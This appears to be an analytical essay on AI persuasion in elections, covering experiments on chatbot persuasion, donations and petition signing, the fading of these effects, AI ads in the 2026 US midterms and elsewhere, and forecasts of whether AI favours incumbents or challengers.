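The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice between AI and an advertisement. In the second experiment of the 2026 study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised agreement by 18.7 points and Grok 4 by 11.8. If one side has a much more persuasive model, it may have a real advantage among the voters it reaches.

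### From opinions to actions

In the fourth of their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. They recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. After a conversation with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, though people may be more generous with a bonus they have just received than with their own savings.

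AI can also get people to take political action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) found that a conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Signing took more effort than ticking a box in a survey, because participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address.

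The chatbot versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Of eight strategies, giving information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting people to sign. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others. The chatbot changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while most of the additional signatures came from people who did.

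A party with many sympathisers who rarely vote might therefore gain more by using AI to mobilise them than to persuade opponents. The number of sympathisers would then matter more than whether the party was in office. But signing a petition online is easier than voting, so the effect on turnout could be much smaller.

### How quickly the effects fade

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments answered the policy questions again. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (margin of error 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

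The researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance, and many participants did not return for it. Still, a small effect that lasts this long suggests that participants were not just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

Much of the effect survives for the first few weeks. In the 2025 British study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Vargiu and Nai report that about a third remained in Lin's American experiment. A conversation in the last week of a campaign could therefore matter far more on polling day than one the previous winter. The effect of Rick Perry's television advertisements in Texas faded faster, so AI's effects may last longer than those of advertising.

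### How many voters would take part?

Suppose that 2% of voters have one such conversation and that 1.9 points of its effect remain on election day. Average opinion across the electorate then moves by 0.02 × 1.9, or about 0.04 points on the 100-point attitude scale. The change in votes could be even smaller, since most people can move a point or two without changing whom they vote for.

Two things could raise the figure a lot. One is a larger audience and the other is better timing, as these examples show:

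| Voters who have a conversation | Effect remaining on election day | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.9 points | 0.04 points |
| 2% | 12.9 points | 0.26 points |
| 20% | 1.9 points | 0.38 points |
| 20% | 12.9 points | 2.58 points |

The effect in the last row would matter in many elections, but it requires a fifth of the electorate to talk to a persuasive chatbot just before voting, with no answer from the other side. A campaign is unlikely to achieve that by sending messages to strangers, but an assistant that people already use might come closer. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that about half of American adults use chatbots, so two in five of those users would make up a fifth of all adults. However, the 12.9 points come from models instructed to persuade, and most assistants are not trying to win people over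 to one candidate.

Repeated conversations might also increase the effect. If ten conversations each left a shift of 1.9 points and the effects added up, the 2% of voters who took part would move by 19 points and the average voter by 0.38. Hackenburg and his co-authors list the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research. The effects might build up as people come to trust the chatbot, or later conversations might add little because people have already heard the best arguments.

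The 2% is a guess, and one real test produced a lower figure. In 2025, Chen and colleagues bought advertisements through Meta, Facebook's parent company, inviting people to talk to a chatbot about politics. Even with an offer of $1 to take part, only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, or 0.9%, wrote at least two messages. Participants in the other experiments had agreed to take a paid survey before they met the chatbot, so those experiments give little evidence of how many voters would answer a chatbot that contacted them unprompted.

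Voters also dislike the idea of AI outreach. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name an issue they cared about, then imagine hearing from a campaign on the other side. The scenario varied between participants in whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade them, and whether they would talk to a human campaigner or a chatbot.

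On a 7-point scale, people rated outreach by a chatbot over half a point less acceptable than outreach by a human, and their opinion of the organisation behind it was about half a point lower. They also felt a greater threat to their freedom to make up their own minds, expected less benefit from the contact and had a stronger wish to avoid the campaign in future. People judged the chatbot more harshly even when it only offered information. But they were no less willing to take part with a chatbot than with a human. Willingness was fairly low in both cases, perhaps because few people want to discuss an important issue with the other side.

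AI does not seem to be less persuasive when people know they are talking to it. Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot was equally persuasive whether they told participants it was an AI or a human. Everyone in Lin's experiments knew they were talking to an AI. A campaign could therefore win over some people who talk to its chatbot while annoying others who only hear about it. That risk may deter an incumbent with a comfortable lead more than a challenger who is well behind.

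### The cost of skill and the cost of attention

AI has made skilled advocacy very cheap. Hackenburg's canvassers earned £140 an hour, so a ten-minute conversation cost more than £20 in wages. That pay is unusually high, but even at the £12 an hour that lay persuaders received, the same conversation would have cost £2. In Chen's 2025 experiment, running the AI cost about 5 cents per conversation. A challenger who could never have hired a team of professional persuaders can now use AI that persuades better than they do, at least by text. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, argue that this will reduce the disadvantage of campaigns with little money.

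Getting a voter to start talking to a chatbot costs far more than running the conversation. When Chen and colleagues advertised their chatbot without offering payment, each conversation cost them $3.68, of which $3.63 went on advertising and 5 cents, or about 1%, went on the AI.

The study estimates that persuading one voter would cost between $48 and $74 with a chatbot and about $100 with online video advertisements. This comparison depends heavily on the assumption that a real advertisement has only 1% of the effect it has in a survey, while the chatbot keeps all of its effect. The 1% was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts consulted, and the median was 14%. Using 14% would cut the cost of advertising to about $7 per persuaded voter, far below the chatbot's. The study therefore gives no good reason to think that chatbots are already cheaper.

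A richer campaign could buy more attention, but perhaps not many more conversations. If voters respond as they did to Chen's paid offer, showing it to everyone in an electorate of one million would produce about 8,800 conversations for roughly $32,000. A campaign with $1 million and one with $10 million could both easily afford that. If every 20 conversations win one vote, as Chen assumes, each side would gain about 440 votes. The richer side would gain more votes than the other only if larger payments or better advertisements drew many more people into conversations.

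An existing audience may matter more than money when campaigning with chatbots. A governing party with a long list of supporters can invite them to talk to its chatbot, and so can an outsider with a large online following. A newcomer with neither would have a very persuasive chatbot but hardly anyone to use it. The companies that run popular assistants already have an audience, since millions of people start conversations with their models every day.

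## Who has used AI in elections so far, and did it help them?

In experiments, AI persuades people through conversation, but campaigns in the US midterm elections of November 2026 used it most visibly to make video ads. The Republicans, who held the presidency and both houses of Congress, sponsored most of the AI-made ads that researchers found, and then lost ground. This does not prove the ads failed, because the Republicans might have lost as much or more without them.

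### Counting the ads

*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reports that this total was more than 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 elections. Researchers at Wesleyan University kept a running count during the campaign. Their first results are in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) and their second in *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026). *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports the third.

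| Date of count | AI ads found | Spending on them | Republican or conservative share of ads | Ads with no AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 52% |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 69% |
| 11 October | 220 | $137 million | 81% | Over 70% |

The researchers searched for ads with an AI disclaimer, followed news reports about AI ads, and watched for deepfakes, which show people doing or saying things they never did. In May their staff had only just begun checking ads for other signs of AI, so some of the later growth comes from more thorough searching. Much of the growth was probably real, since 20 of the first 33 ads had appeared since the start of April.

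Deck reports that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups, but 90% is more likely their share of the spending. In October, Republicans accounted for 81% of the ads and 88% of the money. For their share of the ads to reach 90% within a month, they would have had to release about 200 more while nobody else released any.

The counts miss many ads because federal law does not require campaigns to disclose their use of AI. At least 29 states ban or restrict AI in campaign ads, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026), yet most of the ads in the October count had no disclaimer. Researchers can spot an obvious deepfake more easily than an AI-made handshake that replaces stock footage. If Democrats mostly used AI in ways that are hard to spot, the counts exaggerate the difference between the parties.

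The $187 million is what campaigns paid to show ads that contained some AI, not what they paid for the AI itself, and they would have had to buy that airtime for conventional ads too. Even with airtime included, it was less than 3% of all ad spending, which had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (2026).

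### Who used AI, and why

Money alone does not explain why Republicans ran more AI ads. Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026) calculates from official filings that outside groups spent $1.91 billion on the Republican side of House and Senate races and $1.71 billion on the Democratic side. Republicans therefore had about 53% of the two parties' outside money, but 88% of the spending on AI ads in October.

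The parties' attitudes to AI are a better explanation. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that campaigns are slow to adopt new tools because they worry about how their own voters will react. Republican leaders had praised AI, so their campaigns had less to fear. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Trump's White House also set an example by posting AI content that promoted him and attacked his critics. Republican campaigners told Axios that AI ads were cheaper and easier to make than ordinary commercials. The party's Senate campaign committee used AI to analyse data and find small donors.

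Holding the presidency may therefore have encouraged a party to use AI, but office-holders did not necessarily use it more than their challengers. None of the counts separates incumbents from challengers, and many of the sponsors were outside groups. In Kentucky's Republican primary in May, both sides ran AI ads. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) describes one supporting the incumbent congressman, Thomas Massie, that depicted his challenger, Ed Gallrein, abandoning Trump in a foxhole. Gallrein, who had Trump's endorsement, won.

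In Georgia's Republican primary for governor, which had no incumbent, Brad Raffensperger and Burt Jones both used AI to mock their rivals and lost to Rick Jackson. The Democrat Jasmine Crockett used AI to enlarge a crowd in an ad for her Senate campaign in Texas, and also lost her primary. These defeats are only weak evidence that AI doesn't help candidates, because reporters chose to cover the ads that were striking, and in Kentucky one of the two AI users had to lose.

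In the 2024 elections, the best-known American users of AI were outsiders. Three presidential candidates, Francis Suarez, Dean Phillips and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., offered voters chatbot versions of themselves, according to the Social Science Research Council. The chatbots brought them plenty of news coverage, but none of the three came close to winning. OpenAI suspended the Phillips and Kennedy chatbots, but Kennedy's returned using another company's model. A model provider could inconvenience a campaign but could not stop it from using AI while competitors offered similar models.

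The move from outsiders in 2024 to a governing party in 2026 resembles the cycle Gibson proposed for earlier digital tools. But Gibson expected established politicians to take over as a tool became more expensive, whereas AI video was becoming cheaper. Social acceptance seems to have mattered more than cost. PolitiFact cites a November 2025 study that found campaigns were wary of AI because they expected the public and the media to react badly.

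### Why the result does not measure the ads' effect

The president's party usually does badly in midterms. Since 1954, its sitting House members have been far more likely to lose their seats in these elections than the other party's. This pattern can explain Republican losses in 2026 without any effect from AI.

Suppose the national mood cost Republican candidates 4 points. They would finish 3.5 points down if their AI ads won back half a point, 4 points down if the ads did nothing, and 4.5 points down if the ads cost them another half a point. Even if the ads had helped, it would look as if the heaviest users of AI had failed. Nobody can estimate the effect of the national mood precisely enough to tell these three cases apart.

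A backlash against AI could also have hurt the Republicans. Rogelberg cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans, including 63% of Republicans, opposed building data centres in their area. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democrats or their allies ran ads about holding technology companies to account, at an estimated cost of $60 million. The group campaigns on this issue and wants Democrats to keep doing so. The number of ads is good evidence that campaigns expected the message to work, but not that it worked.

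*Dems to test AI backlash in key House races* (Curi, 2026) reports that one Democratic group spent $4 million on ads attacking four Republican House members in swing districts. All four had voted in 2025 for a budget bill that would have blocked states from regulating AI for ten years. One of them, Tom Barrett of Michigan, lost his seat. But he was defending a competitive district in a bad year for his party, so he might have lost even without the ads.

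This backlash was mainly about policy. A Republican who had voted for the bill could have lost support over it without showing an AI-made ad, so the backlash is weak evidence about AI as a tool of persuasion. Voters may also have resented the AI ads themselves. In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's experiment, people thought less of an organisation that contacted them through a chatbot, but they may not react that way to an AI-made video.

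Comparing candidates who used AI ads with those who did not would be little better than comparing the parties, because a struggling candidate may be more willing to try a provocative deepfake. A campaign could get a clear answer by showing an AI-made ad in some randomly chosen television markets and a conventional ad with the same message in others.

### The Texas governor's race

Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas since 2015, lost to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa even though his side outspent hers five to one on advertising. *The Democrats who won with a fraction of their opponents' cash* (Scribner, 2026) describes similar upsets elsewhere. In Michigan, Barrett's opponent raised $4.2 million to his $8.2 million. In Alabama, two Democrats unseated Republican state legislators, one after raising about $23,000 against $216,000 and the other about $11,000 against $185,000. In North Carolina,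 LaKesha Womack was leading the Republican congressman Tim Moore on the day after the election, having raised $59,000 to his $3 million.

Candidates' own accounts leave out some of the help they received. Hinojosa got $1 million from the Democratic Governors Association and $1.2 million from the governor of Illinois. Scribner also chose races that ended in upsets, so we cannot use those races to estimate how often the poorer side wins. In one Georgia House race, the Republican incumbent won after raising $2.2 million against his challenger's $8.4 million.

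Still, Hinojosa's win fits the evidence that advertising late in a general election persuades few people, so Abbott's extra ads may have added little.

There is no sign that AI made up for Hinojosa's smaller budget, so we should be cautious about crediting AI for future wins. An underfunded challenger who uses a chatbot and wins in a year like 2026 may have won because of the national mood.

### Talking to voters by text message

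Campaigns also used AI to hold conversations with voters, which is closer to what researchers have tested in experiments. The company Convos builds a chatbot for each candidate from their website, past remarks and talking points, according to Deseret News (2026). In almost all campaigns of this kind, a person writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. Voters can text the number again at any time during the campaign.

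In July 2026, Convos told NPR that it had worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and about 50 so far in 2026. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) also reports that another company, Vector Political, said it had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. That is about one conversation per 100 texts, close to the 0.9% of people who talked to Chen's chatbot after seeing an online advertisement for it.

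Vector Political also said that 5% to 10% of people reply, and that 10% to 20% of those who reply exchange ten or more messages. On those figures, between 0.5% and 2% of the people it contacts have a long conversation. Some of the replies may just be requests to stop.

If every 20 conversations won one vote, as Chen and colleagues assumed for their chatbot, 30,000 conversations would win 1,500 votes across all of the company's clients. This estimate is probably too high, because Chen's participants had agreed to take part in a study. The figures come from companies that sell the service, and none of the figures measures votes.

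Earlier attempts by telephone did worse. In the 2024 election, the company Civox made hundreds of thousands of AI robocalls for about a dozen campaigns, including that of Matthew Diemer, a Democrat running for Congress in Ohio. Fewer than 10% of people picked up, and most who answered Diemer's calls hung up within seconds, according to The New York Times' *The year of the AI election that wasn’t* (2024). AI made the calls cheaper, but robocalls with human voices had similarly low pickup rates.

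Texting bots appeal to campaigns that cannot recruit enough volunteers, even when the candidate dislikes AI. Ace Parsi, a Democrat challenging a Republican congressman in West Virginia, told CBS News (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026) that he was "personally pretty against AI". He also wanted to block new data centres that lacked local support. His campaign still used AI chatbots to text voters, which he described as a way to make people feel that the campaign was listening.

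The bots may turn out to be as valuable for learning what voters care about as for persuading them. They record voters' questions, which campaigns can use to choose their messages. A governing party can already learn what voters want through polls, officials and constituents' letters, so a poorly funded challenger may gain more from the bots. But a campaign that texts more people also collects more answers, and the voters who reply may not be typical of the electorate.

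Other campaigners think the risks are too great. Nathan Rifkin, whose company Scale to Win works for progressive groups, told NPR that a bot might give out false information or people might trick it into making offensive remarks in the candidate's voice. California and North Dakota require campaigns to tell voters in the first message if they are talking to a bot. The companies say most clients do not want publicity, so outside researchers have difficulty finding out which races used the bots, let alone whether they helped.

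### Pakistan, Indonesia, Japan and Hungary

Imran Khan, a former prime minister of Pakistan, was in prison when the country voted in February 2024. His party, the PTI, used an AI copy of his voice to deliver speeches based on notes he passed to his lawyers. The party had lost the right to use its election symbol, so its candidates stood as independents. They won more seats than any single party, but their rivals formed a coalition government and Khan stayed in prison.

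AI helped Khan reach voters despite the state's control over whom they could hear. It is harder to say how many votes this won, since most Pakistanis already knew him and many were angry about his treatment. Winning the most seats did not bring his party to power.

Indonesia voted in the same month. Prabowo Subianto, a former general whom human rights groups accuse of abuses during the Suharto dictatorship, used AI to present himself as a chubby, friendly cartoon character. He won the presidency in the first round with about 59% of the vote, after losing in 2014 and 2019. The avatar may have softened his image among young voters. But by 2024 he was defence minister, and his running mate was the son of the popular outgoing president, Joko Widodo.

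Golkar, a party that backed Prabowo, published an AI video of Suharto, who died in 2008, endorsing its candidates, according to NPR (2024). Khan's party and Golkar both used AI to recreate the voice of a leader whom voters could not otherwise have heard. Khan's party did so from outside the government, while Golkar did so on behalf of a sitting minister.

The clearest success for a newcomer is Team Mirai in Japan. Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer and science-fiction writer, ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 with an AI avatar that answered voters' questions, and finished fifth. He founded Team Mirai in 2025 and won one seat in the upper house that July. In the lower house election of February 2026, the party won 11 of the 465 seats.

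Team Mirai has used AI to collect and sort suggestions from the public, and revised its policies in response. This may have helped the small party respond to the public more than its staff could have alone. But the party also stood out by rejecting the cut in consumption tax that most of its rivals promised, and Anno's expertise in technology was a large part of its appeal. The governing Liberal Democratic Party won a landslide in the same election, so Team Mirai's success with AI did not threaten the government.

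In Hungary the governing party, Fidesz, used AI heavily before the election of April 2026. A senior aide to Prime Minister Viktor Orbán posted a fake video in which the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, appeared to announce pension cuts. Another Fidesz video showed a little girl waiting for her father, who was then executed in a war. It implied that Magyar would drag Hungary into the fighting in Ukraine.

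Magyar's party, Tisza, won easily and ended Orbán's 16 years in power. Fidesz already had the support of state broadcasters and much of the private press, so AI was a small addition to its advantage. Hungarians had lived through a weak economy and several scandals, and AI videos did not change that. As in the United States, the videos could have won Fidesz some votes, lost it some or had no effect.

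### Was AI's effect on elections overestimated?

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, published in July 2025, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argued that people had overestimated AI's effect on elections. Many experts had predicted that AI would flood the 2024 elections with convincing falsehoods, but no such disaster followed. They said this was partly because people's attention is limited. The internet already contained far more political content than anyone could read, so adding to it would not make people see more. More realistic fakes would make little difference either, because a misleading caption on a real photograph already satisfied people who wanted to believe it.

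They also argued that AI would struggle to change votes because persuasion is hard in general. People choose parties for many reasons, including their identity, their experience of the economy and what their friends think. Tailoring messages to individuals adds little, and a campaign still has to get voters to notice its messages.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* had reached a similar conclusion from examples around the world. About half of the deepfakes were not meant to deceive. For instance, a candidate in California who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used an AI copy of it to speak to voters. Most of the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI.

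The argument about attention has held up best. About 1% of Vector Political's texts led to conversations, and most people hung up on Diemer's robocalls. The argument about tailored messages has also held up, since tailoring added less than a point in Hackenburg's experiments.

The lack of visible harm in 2024 is now much weaker evidence that AI has little effect on elections. American campaigns spent less than $50,000 on identified AI ads that year, so even a powerful tool would have had little chance to affect the results. Campaigns used AI far more in 2026, and nothing suggests that it decided the midterms. But nobody has ruled out an effect of about one percentage point, which is about the most we could expect from good advertising and is enough to decide a close race.

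The argument that persuasion is generally difficult is also weaker than it was in 2025, because AI has since beaten expert human persuaders in text conversations. That result does not overturn Simon and Altay's conclusion about past elections, since few voters had such conversations with a campaign, but the conclusion now depends more on whether voters will start having them.

Simon and Altay were also sceptical that AI would destroy people's trust in what they see. Ridout is more worried, and told Rogelberg that voters may decide they can no longer believe anything. In a March 2026 poll cited by FiftyPlusOne, 85% of Americans expected AI-made political content to spread misinformation about the midterms, but the poll did not measure whether respondents had become more cynical themselves.

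Better data could settle some of these disagreements. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections* reports that researchers at New York University asked the public for examples of AI in campaigns and received very few from political consultants, who may have feared that voters would disapprove. Researchers have also lost much of their access to data on what people see on social media, and the platforms' archives of political ads have gaps. The least visible use of AI, voters asking ordinary chatbots about candidates, may be the most important to study. These exchanges appear in no archive of political ads, and the voters have chosen to pay attention.

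## What does the record predict for frontier AI in elections?

The record of past technologies is a better starting point for forecasting AI's effects than how impressive the latest model seems. Planners call this approach reference class forecasting. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, divides it into three steps: choose a class of comparable past cases, work out how often each outcome occurred, and use those frequencies to judge the new case. We can then adjust for how AI differs from earlier technologies.

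Flyvbjerg illustrates the method with a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once joined a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. When somebody asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done, he recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years, and Kahneman's team went on to take eight.

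The method works best for projects like roads and railways, which people have built many times. Flyvbjerg warns that comparable cases are harder to find for an unfamiliar technology, and that the method may miss outcomes with no precedent.

### Ten earlier cases

The table leaves out tools that work mainly through surveillance or by helping people organise protests, since they need not change anybody's mind.

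| Technology | Who gained | Who controlled the channel | Did the gain last? | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing in the Reformation | Challengers: reformers, and rulers who joined them | Competing printers under many rulers | Yes, though rulers learned to censor | Good on direction, weak on size |
| US newspapers, 1869–1928 | Neither side | Competing private owners | No gain | Good for parties, moderate for incumbents |
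| US radio, 1930s | Both Roosevelt and his critics | Private stations | Coughlin's effect outlasted his broadcasts | Good for Coughlin, weak for radio overall |
| German radio, 1929–33 | Incumbents: whichever government ran it | The state | Only while that government kept control | Good |
| US television, 1950s–60s | Incumbents: House members, modestly | Licensed private stations | No | Moderate and disputed |
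| NTV in Russia, 1999 | Challengers: opposition parties | A private owner | No, a state-controlled company took over | Good |
| US direct mail, voter data and tested ads | Better-funded campaigns, slightly | Parties, campaigns and platforms | Partly, since rivals copied | Weak |
| Social media accounts | Challengers: newcomers, slightly | Private platforms | Probably not | Moderate for donations, weak for votes |
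| Internet access in Malaysia and Europe | Challengers: opposition parties, in Europe mainly populists | Many publishers | For about a decade | Good |
| Censored internet in China | Incumbents: the regime | The state | Yes, so far | Moderate |

Challengers gained in four of the ten cases and incumbents in three. In the other three, both sides gained, neither did, or the benefit went to whoever had more money. Incumbents gained in both cases where the state ran the channel. In the remaining eight, challengers gained four times and incumbents once.

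Eight cases are too few to estimate a rate precisely. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), which applies the method to a Canadian dam, suggests starting with at least 20 to 30 cases. Even if the eight cases were independent, gains for challengers in four of them would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between 16% and 84%.

The cases are also related. Social media and mobile internet spread through many of the same countries at the same time. One small group of economists contributed to the main studies of German radio, NTV, Twitter donations and 3G, so a flaw in their approach could affect four rows of the table.

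Scholars' preference for dramatic cases probably makes challengers look more successful than they were. Without the Reformation and NTV, challengers gained in only two of the six cases outside state control. The count also depends on which incumbents we mean. American broadband, which the table omits, weakened sitting legislators but could have strengthened the party in government.

The record is therefore better evidence of which side a new technology favours than of how often it does so. Governments usually benefit from a channel they run. On other channels, challengers seem to gain more often than incumbents, but their gains tend to be small or slow. The spread of 3G, for example, reduced the vote share of European governing parties by only about half a percentage point a year.

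### How AI differs

Five features of AI could make the record a poor guide. Of these, AI's replacement of skilled labour most clearly favours challengers. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. But they point out that large organisations could use AI to replace the professional persuaders they employ.

The savings in real campaigns may be modest. *AI and the Future of American Politics* (Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, Schneier on Security, October 2025) reports one group's claim that it drafts fundraising messages in a third less time with AI. *How AI Could Reshape Down-Ballot Campaigns* (Campaigns & Elections) cites a warning that many smaller campaigns lack the money and knowledge to take full advantage of AI.

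Larger consulting firms are also ahead of smaller ones in adopting AI. AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026) surveyed 213 members of the American political consultants' trade association. Among those at firms with more than 25 employees, 61% said their firm paid for enterprise or custom AI tools, compared with 14% at firms with five or fewer. For AI agents, which carry out several steps of a task on their own, the figures were 49% and 33%, a gap that could be partly chance. Replacing skilled labour with AI probably still favours challengers, but by less than the fall in cost suggests.

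AI can also hold conversations, which makes each contact more persuasive, but only if the voter replies. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing their paid invitation to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. That is 0.04% of the people invited, even if AI persuades ordinary voters as well as it persuades paid participants. Candidates with large followings could start more conversations, but they include both incumbents and famous outsiders, so it is hard to say whom conversational AI favours.

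The falling price of AI should help challengers a little, because rich campaigns cannot keep a cheap tool to themselves for long. We can be fairly confident that this effect is small. Almost all the money in Chen's test went on attracting voters, so further price cuts would save campaigns very little. Cost also came last among the ten challenges that consultants reported in the AAPC survey.

Restricted access would favour incumbents slightly. AI companies sometimes offer a new model only to selected customers at first, and a governing party or wealthy campaign is more likely to be chosen than an obscure challenger. But the 2025 British experiments suggest that greater size alone makes a model only slightly more persuasive. Special training in persuasion might give a model a larger advantage, though rivals could train a freely available model in the same way.

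The role of AI providers, which stand between campaigns and voters, is the hardest feature to assess. Hackenburg et al. note that providers could tilt a contest by choosing which positions their models will argue for, even if both sides had equal access. So far, providers' rules have not kept campaigns from using their models. Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that 39 congressional candidates paid for OpenAI subscriptions despite limits on campaign use, though some may have used them only for permitted tasks.

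Campaigns can also switch providers, as Kennedy's did in 2024. Voters who rely on a single assistant are less likely to compare its answers with a competitor's, so a provider may have more influence over them than over campaigns. This influence could have a larger effect than any of the other four features, but whether it favoured incumbents or challengers would depend on what the provider wanted and which government could put pressure on it.

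### What others expect

Schneier and Sanders expect AI to make the biggest difference for challengers to incumbents in safe seats. They argue it gives these candidates a useful tool and a way to make headlines. Jason Palmer, a little-known Democrat who used AI avatars heavily, beat President Joe Biden in the 2024 primary in American Samoa, although only 91 people voted. In Virginia, two challengers debated an AI version of Congressman Don Beyer after he declined to take part.

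The publicity will probably fade as AI becomes ordinary, and Schneier and Sanders expected voters to be used to it by 2026. The practical help could last, but it would rarely change who wins a safe seat in a general election. A challenger who rises from 35% to 38% still loses by 24 points. Primaries are more promising for challengers because persuasion seems easier there. Schneier and Sanders say nobody can be sure of AI's overall effect, since campaigners, organisers, citizens and governments will all use it differently.

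*AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (Schneier on Security, 2025) predicted that one party would do most of the AI campaigning and might gain a systematic advantage. One party did do most of the AI advertising, but there is no good evidence that this gave it an advantage.

The gap between the parties in AI use came more from choice than from access. Axios reports that the Democratic National Committee barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but allowed Google's Gemini. In the AAPC survey, 64% of Republican consultants used AI daily, compared with 49% of Democrats. Yet Democratic campaign technology seemed to have more investment. Schneier and Sanders report that one progressive fund had invested $50 million since 2017, while a Republican counterpart had announced a single investment of $50,000 since 2022.

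Many people who work in politics expect AI to bring large changes. Mark Meckler, an organiser interviewed in Davis Vanguard's *AI Could Empower Insurgent Candidates in 2026 Elections* (2026), thinks it will change who can compete. Pazzanese's *You like Ike* (2026) reports that strategists foresee "seismic shifts" in American political life. But in a 2025 survey of political consultants, 41% expected AI to transform their business and 54% did not (Campaigns & Elections, *Most Political Consultants Are Using AI, Study Finds*).

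Campaigns & Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI* found that 74% of 68 campaign professionals thought that within an election cycle or two, campaigns would need AI to compete. If they are right, AI may not give either side a lasting lead, because every serious campaign will have it.

Two sceptics emphasise the difference between experiments and real campaigns. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, still sees attention as the main obstacle, as he and Altay did in 2025. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI were as persuasive in practice as in studies, we should already see the results, since any campaign or intelligence agency can use it. The absence of visible results makes a very large effect unlikely, but it is weak evidence against an effect of half a point, which nobody would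 notice without a careful study.

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* found that 61% of AI experts expected AI to harm US elections over the next 20 years, while 11% expected it to benefit them. But that harm could mean more false information or less trust, without giving incumbents or challengers an advantage.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a site that combines many people's predictions, have considered narrower questions. They gave a 66% chance that Meta would report AI-driven covert activity aimed at the 2024 US election (Metaculus' *Will Meta claim that there was AI-driven "coordinated inauthentic behavior* (2023)). They thought it much less likely, at 1%, that a politician in a G20 country would blame a major election defeat on a deepfake before 2025 (Metaculus' *Will a politician claim they lost a major election* (2023)), and none did.

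Traders on a play-money prediction market, *Will AI have a significant impact on a national (general) election*, have put the chance of such an impact in a developed country by 2028 at 82%. The threshold is low, because any noticeable change in voters' behaviour or perceptions that people could attribute to AI would count. None of these surveys or forecasting questions covers whether AI will help incumbents or challengers.

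### Forecasts to 2028

The probabilities below are judgements based on the record rather than calculations from it. They are for a typical national election in 2027 or 2028, compared with the same election without AI persuasion by campaigns or by the assistants people use every day. A substantial gain is more than one percentage point of the vote or, where elections are not free, of public support. The incumbent is the governing party where elections are free and the regime elsewhere.

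| Setting | Challengers gain substantially | No substantial net gain | Incumbents gain substantially |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open elections, equal access to models | 10% | 85% | 5% |
| Open elections, unequal access | 8% | 80% | 12% |
| Regimes that control the channel | 5% | 60% | 35% |

The forecast for equal access starts with the six less dramatic cases outside state control. Challengers eventually gained substantially in one of the six, internet access, and House incumbents did in another, television. Both technologies took a decade or more to have that effect, and campaigns only began using AI widely in 2026, so each side's chance of a substantial gain by 2028 should be well below one in six. The chance is higher for challengers because they have more to gain from cheap skilled labour and from becoming known. Everyday assistants account for most of the remaining chance on both sides,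 since they already have an audience.

If access is unequal, either side could be better equipped, but the governing party is more likely to have the money, data and connections, which is why its figure is higher. With AI reaching as few voters as it does now, though, even a large difference between models would win few votes. In one experiment, the share of people whose views changed was about 7 percentage points higher with Claude Sonnet 4.5 than with Grok 4. If each side talked to a different 2% of voters just before polling day, the side with the better model would gain about 0.14 percentage points more of the vote. For a one-point advantage, each side would have to reach nearly 15% of voters. Both estimates assume that changing someone's view of a policy also changes their vote.

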